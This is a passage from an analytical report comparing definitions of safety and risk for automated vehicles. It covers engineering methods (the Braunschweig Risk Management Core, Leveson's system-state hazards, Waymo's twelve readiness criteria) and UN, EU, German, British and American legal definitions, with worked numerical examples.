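Koopman and Widen's term "loss" also includes negative effects on society. Nolte and colleagues object that "loss" mostly moves the complexity to another word, because it describes the effects of harm instead of the harm itself. Suppose the wheelchair user and her neighbours petition the council, which bans the robots. The ban is an adverse outcome and so arguably a loss. For Nolte and colleagues, the harm was the blocked kerb, and the petition shows that people don't accept it. Counting both the blocked kerb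 and the ban would count one problem twice, but an operator who counts only the ban might lobby against it without stopping the robots from blocking the kerb.

Nolte and colleagues also think Koopman and Widen overlook how broad existing definitions of risk are. They cite risk researchers such as Baruch Fischhoff, who in 1984 called the definition of risk "inherently controversial".

The objection about double counting is good. The claim that existing definitions were broad enough is less convincing, because car engineers work from ISO 26262, which restricts harm to people's health, and a 1984 journal article doesn't oblige them to use a broader definition. Companies can therefore choose whether to widen theirs. The Braunschweig definition also has an odd gap. If a robotaxi kills a stray dog, Koopman and Widen count the death as a loss, whereas the Braunschweig group would need to find a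 stakeholder whose values the death violated.

### The Risk Management Core

Salem and colleagues, who include engineers from the car suppliers Bosch and ZF, have turned the group's view of risk into a procedure called the Risk Management Core. Engineers estimate the risk, compare it with a limit and change the design until the risk is below the limit. They need some knowledge of what causes hazards, a catalogue of traffic scenarios and a criterion for acceptable risk before they start.

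They follow each danger along a causal chain from a hazard source, such as a failed component or a functional insufficiency, through a hazardous event to harm. The probability of harm along this chain depends on how often the source takes effect, how much of the time people are exposed, and how often somebody averts the harm.

If the risk is too high, the engineers choose a safety measure. They state how much it would reduce the risk if it always worked, and how reliably it works. They also have to account for any new risk the measure creates, such as when an emergency brake stops the car for no reason.

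The procedure has two rounds. In the first, engineers ask whether a car that does exactly what its specification demands could hurt anyone. In the second, they add the risk from a car that departs from its specification:

risk from specified behaviour + risk from departures < accepted risk

The first round is the important addition, because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe.

Salem and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary fleet of 1,000 driverless vans in Berlin. The specification tells a van to stop if a pedestrian is near a zebra crossing. Someone who crosses the road between the van and the zebra crossing does not meet that condition, so the van keeps going, as specified. Salem and colleagues assume that each van has three near misses a year and that one in 3,000 of these is a fatal collision, which amounts to one death a year for the fleet. With each van driving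 22 hours a day, the rate is:

1 / (1,000 × 22 × 365) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour

Salem and colleagues' acceptance criterion is a positive risk balance, meaning that the vans must pose less risk than human drivers, so they need a figure for human drivers. Berlin recorded one fatal accident involving a pedestrian at a zebra crossing between 2006 and 2011. They average this over the six years, divide by 359 million hours of driving a year, and get about 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per hour. The rate for the vans is about 270 times as high, so the vans do not meet the criterion.

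The published calculation contains an error. It gives the distance driven in Berlin as 8.6 million kilometres a year, which at the stated average of 24 km/h would take only 359,000 hours. With that figure, human drivers would be nearly four times as deadly as the vans, and the vans would pass. The distance is almost certainly wrong, since it is little more than 2 kilometres a year for each inhabitant of Berlin, and 8.6 *billion* would produce the hours that Salem and colleagues use. An advantage of their method is that the numbers are written down, so a reader can find the error, work out which figure is wrong and see that the verdict depends on it. A reader can check much less of an integrity level taken from ISO 26262's lookup table.

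Salem and colleagues then require the van to infer from the traffic situation whether a pedestrian intends to cross. With this change, the hazardous event no longer occurs in either of the two scenarios in their catalogue. They acknowledge that the catalogue is limited. The procedure manages risk only in scenarios that engineers have listed, and in an open environment they can list a new scenario only after somebody thinks of it or a vehicle encounters it.

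The example also counts only deaths. Salem and colleagues deliberately leave the kind of harm open so that stakeholders can apply their own interpretation. An operator could count blocked wheelchair users, but it would have to invent a severity scale and decide how many blocked journeys are as bad as a broken hip. The procedure includes a step for weighing different kinds of risk, but Salem and colleagues only outline it. They do allow several acceptance criteria at once, so an operator could set a separate limit for blocked journeys without weighing them against injuries. That comes close to Koopman and Widen's constraints without redefining risk.

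### Hazard as a state of the system

Leveson set out her approach in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) and, with John Thomas, in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). She begins with losses, meaning damage to anything stakeholders value, including lives, property, the environment and mission success. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings. Designers can try to prevent that state even though they can't control the surroundings. Safety then consists of enforcing constraints that keep the system out of such states.

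Suppose a robotaxi follows a line of traffic over a level crossing. The traffic halts, and the car stops with its rear wheels on the railway tracks. The hazard is the car standing on the tracks, and the worst-case environment includes an approaching train.

An engineer using ISO 26262 would look for a malfunction, and a car that stops on the tracks behind other cars hasn't malfunctioned. ISO 21448 covers this case better, because stopping on the tracks is hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level. But its method requires engineers to look for the triggering conditions, and the list of these has no natural end. The car might stop there because it is waiting for a remote worker to answer, because a passenger has opened a door, or because of something nobody has thought of. Engineers using Leveson's approach can write the main constraint without knowing the cause: the car must not enter a crossing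 until there is room for it on the far side.

They would next ask who or what enforces that constraint. In Leveson's method, engineers draw a diagram of everyone and everything that controls the system, which here includes the driving software, the remote workers, the company's control room and the railway's signallers. For each of them, the engineers ask how the hazard could result from taking an action, failing to take it, taking it at the wrong moment, or continuing it for too long or too short a time.

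This reveals dangers that are easy to miss when looking only at the car. A remote worker's instruction to wait is harmless in a side street but deadly on a level crossing. The robotaxi's own fallback, stopping, also normally reduces risk but creates the hazard on the tracks, so the software needs an exception that makes the car drive on, through a lowered barrier if necessary.

The company might instead plan to warn the railway whenever a car gets stuck. Suppose trains approach at 40 metres per second and brake at 0.7 metres per second squared. A train then needs about 1,140 metres to stop:

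40² / (2 × 0.7) ≈ 1,140

At full speed the train covers that distance in about 29 seconds. If the warning reaches the train driver 90 seconds after the car stops, any train due at the crossing within the first two minutes will reach it before it can stop. The warning is still useful when a car has broken down, but the company can't rely on it for short stops and has to keep its cars from entering a crossing they may be unable to leave.

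Defining a hazard as a system state helps considerably in an open environment, because there are far fewer dangerous states than ways of getting into them. A constraint on the state also covers causes that engineers have not imagined. For example, Cruise's robotaxi dragged a pedestrian because of a complicated chain of errors, but the dangerous state was simply a car moving with a person underneath it.

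Someone still has to think of the hazardous state. The definition also needs a limit, because almost any state of a moving car can lead to a loss in bad enough surroundings. A robotaxi driving down a street at 20 mph can kill a child who runs out at the wrong moment. Leveson and Thomas therefore count only states that the system doesn't need to be in to do its job. Driving in general is then not a hazard, but engineers must still decide whether particular kinds of driving are, such as driving at 20 mph past a row of parked cars.

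### What happens without probability

Leveson deliberately leaves the likelihood of a loss out of her definition of a hazard. She doubts that anyone can give a credible probability for the failures of complex software or for human decisions, and she thinks that a bad estimate can lead engineers to ignore a real danger.

The drawback of this definition becomes clear if the robotaxi company has two level crossings to deal with and money for only one. If a car stands on the tracks for two minutes, the chance that a train is due in that time is 40 per cent on a commuter line with a train every five minutes, and about 0.14 per cent on a freight line with one train a day. Under the definition, both situations are the same hazard with the same worst outcome, so the company has no reason to start with the commuter line, even though that is clearly the sensible choice.

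The company also cannot say when it has done enough. If the software misjudges the space beyond a crossing once in ten million times, deciding whether that counts as enforcing the constraint requires a number. Claiming that robotaxis are safer than human drivers requires one too. Koopman and Widen avoid this difficulty by allowing limits on risk among their constraints.

The company can still take measurements without using probability. It can search its driving records and count every time a car entered a crossing without room to leave it. This can reveal a problem long before a train hits a car.

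### Waymo's twelve criteria

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company judges its cars' readiness, and Waymo has since connected that framework to the standards. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and sorts hazards into three classes. Architectural hazards are built into the vehicle, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how the vehicle drives, such as passing too close to other people. In-service operational hazards come from running the service, such as an intruder getting into a car.

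Waymo has also widened its idea of harm somewhat. Some of its methods include the risk of breaking traffic law or other regulations (legal risk) and how risky the car feels to people.

The definition does not specify when a car can be released. Waymo acknowledges in *safe to deploy* (2025) that the industry has no consensus on how to make the case for readiness. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) proposes twelve criteria based on Waymo's practice.

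| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the causes of hazards, including malfunctions, functional insufficiencies and misuse, and reduced those above a risk target |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much damage it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each requirement, and how much risk any failure poses |
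| Collision avoidance testing | How well the car handles conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference model of good driving |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slow driving and strandings that require someone to retrieve the car |
| Rules of the road | Test scores for compliance, and rates of violation for the rules Waymo has prioritised |
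| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Performance in scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
| Risk management | Differences between intended and actual behaviour, with deadlines for resolving any risk above "very low" |
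| Field safety | Problems that emerge in service, with the option of suspending all or part of it |

The list addresses several of critics' objections to a single crash rate. It has separate entries for traffic law, people outside the car, and cars that get in the way. The high-severity criterion also addresses the heavy tail of rare hazards by tracking how often new dangerous scenarios appear.

The list can miss cars stalling together, as they later did in the San Francisco power cut. Favarò and colleagues suggest measuring improper stops by their duration relative to how much the cars drive, but this average doesn't show whether the stops happen at the same time. Waymo separately reviews whether its operations and incident teams are ready for a release, and the reviewers would have had to notice then that a blackout could overwhelm the remote staff.

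The criterion on traffic rules was published four months before an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. The car may have fallen short of Waymo's target, the target may have been too lenient, or Waymo may not have given school buses priority. Outsiders can't tell which, because Favarò and colleagues publish no targets. They argue that the industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure and then set minimum values.

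### How Waymo decides on a release

Three levels of Waymo's organisation take part in the release decision. Each assessment method has an owner, who recommends targets and reports on how the new software performed. A steering committee of senior managers and technical leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A safety board approves the targets before the evaluation and decides afterwards whether to release the software.

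The board combines the results by judgement because, according to Favarò and colleagues, a complete numerical sum of risks from so many different sources is not currently achievable. No criterion formally outranks the others, and one poor result seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked a release or restricted a service. Koopman and Widen, by contrast, would reject a car that breaks even one constraint.

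Waymo's approach is more flexible, and some flexibility is reasonable when the measurements are uncertain. A rigid rule might block an update that scores slightly worse on slow driving, even if the update prevents many collisions. But the same flexibility would let a board accept too many traffic violations because the predicted crash rate looks good, and someone outside the company would not know it had done so.

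The board can also approve a release with conditions. It can exclude dense fog, introduce the software gradually, or limit how many miles the fleet may drive and in which cities. Suppose a new version could injure someone as often as once in 500,000 miles. If the board allows it 100,000 miles before reviewing the results, it should expect at most 0.2 injuries, and halving the mileage would halve that figure. Limiting mileage is a sensible way to limit the damage from an undiscovered fault, but it doesn't reduce the danger to a pedestrian who steps in front of one of the cars.

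### Who checks the decision

Favarò and colleagues, citing Leveson, acknowledge that companies tend to fill safety cases with favourable evidence. Waymo therefore had its safety case written by a team led by certified safety experts who had not developed or carried out the methods they were describing. The owners of those methods check the text for accuracy, and another reviewer looks for bias. All of these people may well be rigorous, but they work for the same company as the people who want to launch the service.

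The Braunschweig group helped run a process with an outside check, though for a much smaller undertaking. *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (Loba, Graubohm and Maurer, 2024) describes how a research project approved four prototypes for public demonstration. The five-stage plan began with manual driving at about 5 km/h and ended with driverless demonstrations on a test track. An independent certification agency accompanied tests, reviewed the safety work and recommended for or against each release, and the project's own committee then decided. In May 2023 the prototypes drove in public, three of them with passengers.

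The prototypes lacked the proven components of a production car, so the project had good reason to ask for an outside review. A test track is far easier to assess than the streets of San Francisco. But outside review could also work for a larger fleet, because the reviewer can read confidential targets without the company having to publish them.

### Values, measurement and existing practice

The three approaches differ most in where they leave room for judgement.

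| | Braunschweig group | Leveson | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the values | Stakeholders, through acceptance criteria that the procedure takes as given | Stakeholders, by naming the losses they want to prevent | Waymo's experts propose targets and its safety board approves them |
| What engineers can measure | Probability and severity, where they have data and a scale for the harm | Violations of constraints | Results for many of the criteria, but no overall total |
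| What survives of current practice | Risk, hazard logs, safety goals and integrity | The search for hazards, but not the grading of risk | Nearly everything, including the definition of safety |

The Braunschweig group and Leveson both give stakeholders the deciding role, but neither settles how to choose the stakeholders or what to do when they disagree. Salem and colleagues say that acceptance criteria require negotiation across society and place that task outside the scope of their work. Waymo decides on its acceptance criteria itself. People who ride a school bus or wait for an ambulance have no seat on its safety board, so their values count only if an employee or a regulator reflects those values in a target.

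The Braunschweig procedure is the most promising for measuring risk, but it also needs the most data. For the level crossing, an engineer could use it to multiply the chance of a car stopping on the tracks by the chance of a train arriving and the severity of the collision. The train timetable is easy to obtain, but the chance that a car will stop there for an unforeseen reason is much harder to estimate. Leveson's constraint is most useful here. The two approaches fit together reasonably well, since an engineer can use her definition to find the hazard and then estimate the probability to decide which crossing to deal with first.

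Waymo's approach requires the fewest changes to the standards, which improves its chances of adoption. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, 2026), a journal version of the twelve criteria, offers them as a contribution to international discussions about certification. However, Favarò and colleagues warn that the criteria are not sufficient without the processes, staff and tools behind them. The criteria also depend heavily on records from earlier driving. The operator of a thousand delivery robots could easily copy the list, but would then need to know how often human couriers bump into people on pavements, and such collisions are rarely reported to the police.

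## What the law means by safe: UN, European, German, British and American rules

Koopman and Widen want risk limits set from outside the company, and the Braunschweig group's procedure needs an accepted level of risk before it can start. Governments are the obvious source for both, and they have now written a good deal of law about automated vehicles. But Nolte and colleagues reviewed UN, EU, German and British texts in 2025 and found that none of them defines safety or risk. Most of the rules instead compare the vehicle with a human driver, though the kind of driver used for comparison differs between rules.

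### The UN rules of June 2026

Governments agree on technical rules for vehicles at a UN body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations. On 24 June 2026 it adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation has two versions because the forum's members belong to two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for members of a 1958 agreement, most of which have a public authority approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for members of a 1998 agreement, including the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and small four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that follows vehicle regulation.

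According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the central principle of the January 2026 draft is that an automated driving system must be "free from unreasonable safety risk" and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. If these are separate conditions, a car could meet one without the other. For example, Cruise's robotaxis might have matched a careful driver on average in 2023, but software that could move a car with a person underneath it would still have been an unreasonable risk.

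The draft relies on a safety case, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains, and sets no single figure that a vehicle must reach. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that the manufacturer must support the safety case with simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, covering the whole operational design domain. According to UN News (2026), simulation tools must meet strict credibility criteria, and each vehicle must store safety-relevant data for regulators.

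The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, meaning the policies, staff and procedures it uses to find and control risks from the vehicle's design until its retirement. Auditors examine the company as well as the car. Before October 2023, for example, an auditor could have asked Cruise who had the authority to take its fleet off the road and what evidence would lead them to do so.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. That makes sense for an open environment, where no list of tests can include every hazard, but it means much depends on how strict the safety case's reviewers are. In September 2026 the UK pointed out that some requirements in No. 185 have no matching assessment provision,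 and vice versa. Two authorities could easily handle these gaps differently.

### How good a competent and careful driver is

The standard excludes drunk and distracted drivers, which makes it stricter than a comparison with the average driver. Suppose human drivers in a city have four crashes per million miles, and those who are sober, rested and attentive have two. An automated system with three crashes per million miles is safer than the average driver but does not meet the standard. The crash rate for sober, rested and attentive drivers is hard to measure because nobody records how many miles they drive.

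GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises guidance that the UK proposed in May 2026 on how to apply the standard. Manufacturers would explain how they arrive at the level of a competent and careful driver. They could use either a reference driver, such as a computer model with a fixed reaction time and braking strength, or a description of good behaviour, such as slowing down beside a row of parked cars.

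The choice can decide whether a car passes. Suppose the reference driver takes 1.2 seconds to react, then brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), the distance needed to stop is:

13.9 × 1.2 + 13.9² / (2 × 7.5) ≈ 30 metres

If a child steps out from between parked cars 25 metres ahead, the reference driver hits the child at about 30 km/h. An automated car that does the same matches the reference driver, but a careful person might have slowed to 30 km/h on seeing the parked cars and would then have stopped in about 15 metres. A model that covers only reactions includes the driver's competence but omits much of the care. Exponent and Koopman disagreed in much the same way about Cruise's first impact.

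By July, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the proposed guidance did not presume that any approach was better than the others, and it let manufacturers use several. It also called for care in selecting and interpreting data on human drivers, and for attention to national differences. Some flexibility is unavoidable because a shuttle on a fixed route and a robotaxi on a freeway need different evidence. But a manufacturer could try several methods and present only the one its car passes. An authority could prevent this by agreeing on the method with the manufacturer before seeing any results.

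The guidance is part of a longer draft document that explains how to interpret the two regulations and what evidence to provide. It adds no obligations (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The forum could adopt it in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026).

### Reporting after release, and where a car may stop

Manufacturers must keep monitoring their vehicles in service and report how they perform, so an approval is closer to a provisional finding than a final one. The value of the reports depends on what companies have to count.

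In May 2026, SAE, an engineering society that writes vehicle standards, proposed a narrow reading of "unreasonable risk". Under its wording, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises, a performance problem would count as an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity made it one "within the declared ODD" (operational design domain). This would spare regulators many trivial reports, but it leaves "unreasonable" undefined and is poorly suited to cases where a car has left its ODD. If a company excludes closed freeway lanes from the ODD, it could argue that driving into one is not an unreasonable risk in this sense, even though people need to know when that happens.

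Companies may also report warning signs that come before a crash. Researchers for the European Commission tested some of these on American driving records containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The most successful measure was the distance to the vehicle in front. It scored 0.883, which means it ranked a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 times in 100. Time to collision, which also takes speed into account, scored 0.832. Such measures could reveal that a car follows too closely long before it hits anyone, but they don't help with a car that stands still in front of a fire station.

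The UN group calls the outcome of a fallback a "mitigated risk condition", whereas older rules call it a "minimal risk condition". The newer term is more accurate, because a stopped car still poses some risk. However, a UK paper of September 2026 lists the definition among several open questions, along with what a car must do once it has stopped. China's mandatory standard, published on 30 July 2026, keeps the older term. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Level 3 car must carry out a manoeuvre to reach a "minimum risk condition" if the person on standby fails to take over. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

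Where the car should stop is also unsettled. Under a proposal from July, a fallback fails if the system does not reach a safe state in the way the manufacturer's safety case sets out. The drafters removed a passage about the choice of stopping place. On this wording, a robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane has apparently not failed if its safety case said it would stop there. The group agreed to discuss again stopping places that might have contributed to a collision with the stationary car, but this does not cover cases where the car delays an ambulance without a collision.

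The agenda for a second phase of work includes emergency vehicles and remote assistance, with draft proposals due by January 2029. The UK has suggested considering what a car should do when expected remote support does not arrive. San Francisco's blackout in December 2025 would be a good test case. At the current pace, international rules on waiting for remote staff could be more than two years away.

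### Whether a dog is a road user

In May 2026 Sentient Futures, a group concerned with how new technology affects animals, proposed changing paragraph 2.21 of the draft UN regulation to include animals among "other road users". GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reproduces the official account of the discussion. The experts noted that an annex already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some of them called the definition critical and asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. They postponed the matter until July, so the forum adopted the regulation in June without the change.

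The EU definition of unreasonable risk covers only the risk to a vehicle's occupants and "other road users". It therefore matters whether a law mentions animals in an annex or includes them in its definition of road users. A car may have to detect a dog because hitting it could injure a passenger or make another driver swerve, but the danger to the dog itself counts only if the dog is a road user.

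The question about insects is a fair reason to narrow the amendment, but not to leave out dogs and horses. A rule could cover only animals above a certain size, or require a car to avoid an animal only when the car can do so without endangering people. Braking hard for a squirrel on a freeway could cause a worse accident than it prevents.

At the July session, proposals for the guidance document took up the same idea. One of them, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would interpret "other road user" to include two classes. The first is people who use the road deliberately and know the rules. The second is "other sentient entities" that might be in a vehicle's path but cannot be expected to react predictably, such as children and animals. It is unclear whether this includes insects, since scientists disagree about whether they are sentient. But grouping animals with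 children makes sense for engineering, because neither can be relied on to get out of the way.

A second proposal would add animals to the examples of driving situations a car might encounter. The third would add children and animals, including those "under the vehicle carriage", to a list of safety-relevant objects. The reference to those under the vehicle would have been a useful prompt for Cruise's engineers.

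GlobalAutoRegs's incomplete list of changes accepted in July covers safety management, reporting and the introduction. Even if the group accepted the proposals about animals, guidance without new obligations would be weaker than the change to the definition that Sentient Futures asked for.

### The older UN rule and the EU regulation

UN Regulation No. 157, which predates No. 185, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane while a driver remains available. EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles. Nolte and colleagues find that safety is relative in both regulations and means the absence of unreasonable risk. No. 157 also refers to collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, which implies that some other collisions will still happen.

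In No. 157, a risk is unreasonable if the overall level of risk to the driver, occupants and other road users is higher than with a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Nolte and colleagues attribute the same comparison to the EU regulation, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) omits the words "competently and carefully". It compares the automated vehicle with "a manually driven vehicle in comparable transportation services and situations" within the operational design domain. In the earlier example, the risk from a system with three crashes per million miles would therefore be unreasonable under No. 157 but not under the EU regulation, provided the four crashes came from comparable services and situations.

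The EU wording is better in one respect, because it specifies where to make the comparison. A robotaxi that drives only on dry city streets has to do better than people do on dry city streets. Nolte and colleagues point out that No. 157 lacks this restriction, so a manufacturer could compare a car that works only on motorways with people driving on all kinds of roads.

Both definitions refer to the *overall* level of risk, so neither would rule out Koopman and Widen's hypothetical cars that halve total deaths but double pedestrian deaths. Other provisions may still rule them out. Both rules require vehicles to obey traffic law, and the EU regulation requires them to prioritize protecting human life. But neither requirement clearly prohibits shifting risk from people in cars to pedestrians.

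Both rules cover dangers that arise with or without a fault. The EU regulation defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions, and operational safety as the absence of unreasonable risk when no system has failed. Operational safety covers missed detections, fog, low sun and foreseeable mistakes by passengers or other road users. Nolte and colleagues object that the EU definition of functional safety omits the words "electric/electronic systems" and so, taken literally, includes every source of hazard. That seems too strong, because the definition is still limited to malfunctioning behaviour. It might include a mechanical fault, but not a camera that works properly and misses a pedestrian.

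Injury is the main kind of harm in the EU regulation, although its definition of emergency operation also covers property damage. Its definition of a minimal risk condition covers only "the risk of a crash", so a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance at a dark junction still meets that definition.

The manufacturer must supply its acceptance criteria and a statement that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks. The authority assesses the evidence against the regulation's requirements. This gives an outsider the access that critics of Waymo's unpublished targets want, but the public may still not see the numbers.

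The European Commission amended the regulation in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). One reason the Commission gives, quoted by Europalov, is that it had to adapt several definitions to align EU law with the developing UN framework. The most immediate effect is on self-parking cars. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that the amendment removed the limit on how many of these cars manufacturers could have approved.

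### The contradiction in German law

Germany was the first country to regulate the approval of automated vehicles for its own market. It amended its Road Traffic Act for Level 3 vehicles in 2017 and for Level 4 vehicles in 2021, and a 2022 regulation, the AFGBV, contains the detailed rules. Nolte and colleagues, whose translations appear here, find that the AFGBV uses several incompatible ideas of safety.

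| Provision of the AFGBV | Requirement | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Section 4 | Operation must not "endanger the life and limb of persons" | No risk at all |
| Section 6 | The authority must revoke a permit if such hazards "cannot be ruled out" | No risk at all |
| Section 9 | No significant danger beyond the general risk typical of local traffic | About as safe as human drivers |
| Annex 1 | Test cases must be able to show that safety is "increased" compared with human-driven vehicles | Safer than human drivers |

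Suppose human drivers in a German town seriously injure ten people per 100 million kilometres. A driverless shuttle with the same rate satisfies section 9 but not the standard in Annex 1. If its makers reduce the rate to eight, it satisfies both, but it still endangers people, so on a literal reading it breaks section 4. Only a shuttle that could never hurt anyone would satisfy all four provisions, and such a shuttle probably could not operate in traffic.

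A court would be unlikely to read section 4 that way, since a regulation written to permit automated vehicles is hardly meant to ban them all. The Road Traffic Act also accepts that some harm is unavoidable and gives human life the highest priority in such cases. Nolte and colleagues think this could leave room for trade-offs, but they aren't sure the law allows that reading. An engineer choosing between a cautious shuttle and a useful one would not know which choice is legal until a judge decided.

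The AFGBV also refers engineers to the wrong standard. At junctions, a vehicle must keep a time to collision of more than three seconds. A car 35 metres away and approaching at 50 km/h is about 2.5 seconds from collision, so a shuttle may not pull out in front of it unless the manufacturer has done a systematic safety evaluation. The AFGBV presumes that an evaluation is up to date if it follows ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions. But a shuttle that pulls out too soon because its designers chose too small a gap hasn't malfunctioned, so ISO 21448 would be the right standard.

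German law takes a wide view of harm, covering traffic flow and compliance with traffic rules as well as life and limb. If a stopped vehicle endangers traffic safety or traffic flow, the AFGBV requires its immediate removal from the road. Nolte and colleagues call this self-contradictory, because even a state of minimal risk involves some risk. They have a point about the wording, but the provision addresses a case that the EU's definition of a minimal risk condition omits, in which a car is safe where it stops but endangers everyone else.

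The German acts are to be evaluated repeatedly until 2030. Nolte and colleagues recommend using these evaluations to remove the contradictions and to encourage engineers to record the reasons for their trade-offs.

### Britain's separate tests for safe and legal driving

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels "safely" if it travels to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" if it travels with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The Secretary of State, the responsible minister, must set out principles for judging what is acceptably safe. These principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers.

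Because there are two tests, a low crash rate cannot make up for breaking the law. Tesla's rolling stop, for example, was certain to cause an infraction whenever its conditions were met. No reasonable person could call that risk of an infraction acceptably low, even if rolling through empty junctions had never hurt anybody. This is close to Koopman and Widen's idea of separate constraints, but with only two.

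The British test for legality allows occasional mistakes. If a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis meets 20 million red lights a year and wrongly drives through one in a million, it commits 20 infractions a year, and the regulator can decide whether that is low enough. The German Road Traffic Act requires vehicles to be capable of complying with traffic rules by themselves. According to Nolte and colleagues, a literal reading of this requirement could mean that a system loses its permit after the first violation. The British rule is more realistic, but it does not guarantee a pedestrian that the next car will stop, and someone has to decide what rate of infractions is acceptable.

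The Act also deals with inconvenience to the public, which could cover a robotaxi that blocks a street. It makes it a criminal offence to give false or misleading information about a vehicle's safety, though those who took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence may have a defence. This gives companies a strong reason to be careful about the word "safe" in their publicity.

Nolte and colleagues consider the British Act the most consistent of the texts they reviewed, and think it could accommodate a wider idea of safety than physical injury. They are cautious because it is an enabling law, and in 2025 they knew of no detailed rules to implement it. The Act may be consistent partly because it is general. The contradictions in the German law are in the details, which the Secretary of State's principles will also have to cover.

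### Unreasonable risk in American law

American law uses "unreasonable risk" differently. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act defines motor vehicle safety as performance that protects the public against unreasonable risk of accidents, and of death or injury when accidents happen. It doesn't define "unreasonable" or mention a comparison with human drivers. NHTSA does not approve cars before they go on sale, but the manufacturer must recall them if a safety defect emerges afterwards.

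The same words can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same car. Waymo's low crash rate might satisfy the EU definition, but it did not prevent the school-bus recall. The American approach of judging one behaviour at a time protects children at bus stops better than an overall comparison does, but NHTSA usually acts after a car has done something dangerous on a public road.

The United States took part in drafting the UN rules. In its *Notice and Request for Comment* (January 2026), NHTSA asked whether the draft would conflict with existing American standards and how it might affect innovation. Members of the 1998 agreement are expected to begin incorporating all or part of a global regulation into national law, and a country that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing. Adoption at the UN therefore doesn't by itself require an American manufacturer to produce a safety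 case.

For now NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it opened a one-year comment period on a list of possible chapters. One would cover the "behavioral competencies" that Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wants to define. Others would cover emergency responders, work zones, remote assistance, behaviour after a crash, and compliance with local traffic laws. The topics closely match the incidents in San Francisco, Phoenix and Austin.

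Voluntary guidance is quicker to change than a regulation, which helps while engineers are still learning what to test. But a company can ignore it, and NHTSA would then have to rely on recalls. Giving manufacturers the certainty Morrison wants also requires fixed tests, which the UN rules largely avoid.

NHTSA also requires companies to report incidents involving automated vehicles. In 2026 it sought to renew this requirement for three years, with changes to reduce the burden on companies and focus on safety-critical information. Because American regulators do not approve the cars beforehand, they depend on these reports more than European regulators do. If the simpler reports leave out incidents in which a car blocks a fire engine without a collision, such harm will remain largely uncounted.

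### The legal definitions compared

The EU row in the table gives the definition as adopted in 2022, and the German row gives the provisions that Nolte and colleagues reviewed.

| Rule | Test of safety | Comparison with human drivers | Absolute or relative | How authorities apply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (2026) | Free from unreasonable safety risk | At least as good as a competent and careful driver | Relative | Approval under No. 185; national law under No. 26 |
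| UN Regulation No. 157 | Absence of unreasonable risk | No more overall risk than a competently and carefully driven vehicle | Relative | Approval before sale |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Absence of unreasonable risk | No more overall risk than a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations | Relative | Approval before sale |
| German Road Traffic Act and AFGBV | No danger to life and limb in some provisions; no significant extra danger in another | As good as human drivers in one provision, better in another | Both | Permits that the authority can revoke |
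| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | "Acceptably safe", with a separate test for legality | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers | Relative | Authorisation under the minister's safety principles |
| US National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act | Protection against unreasonable risk of accidents, death and injury | None in the definition | Relative | Recalls after sale |

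## Drones, machinery and AI law: the terms outside road traffic

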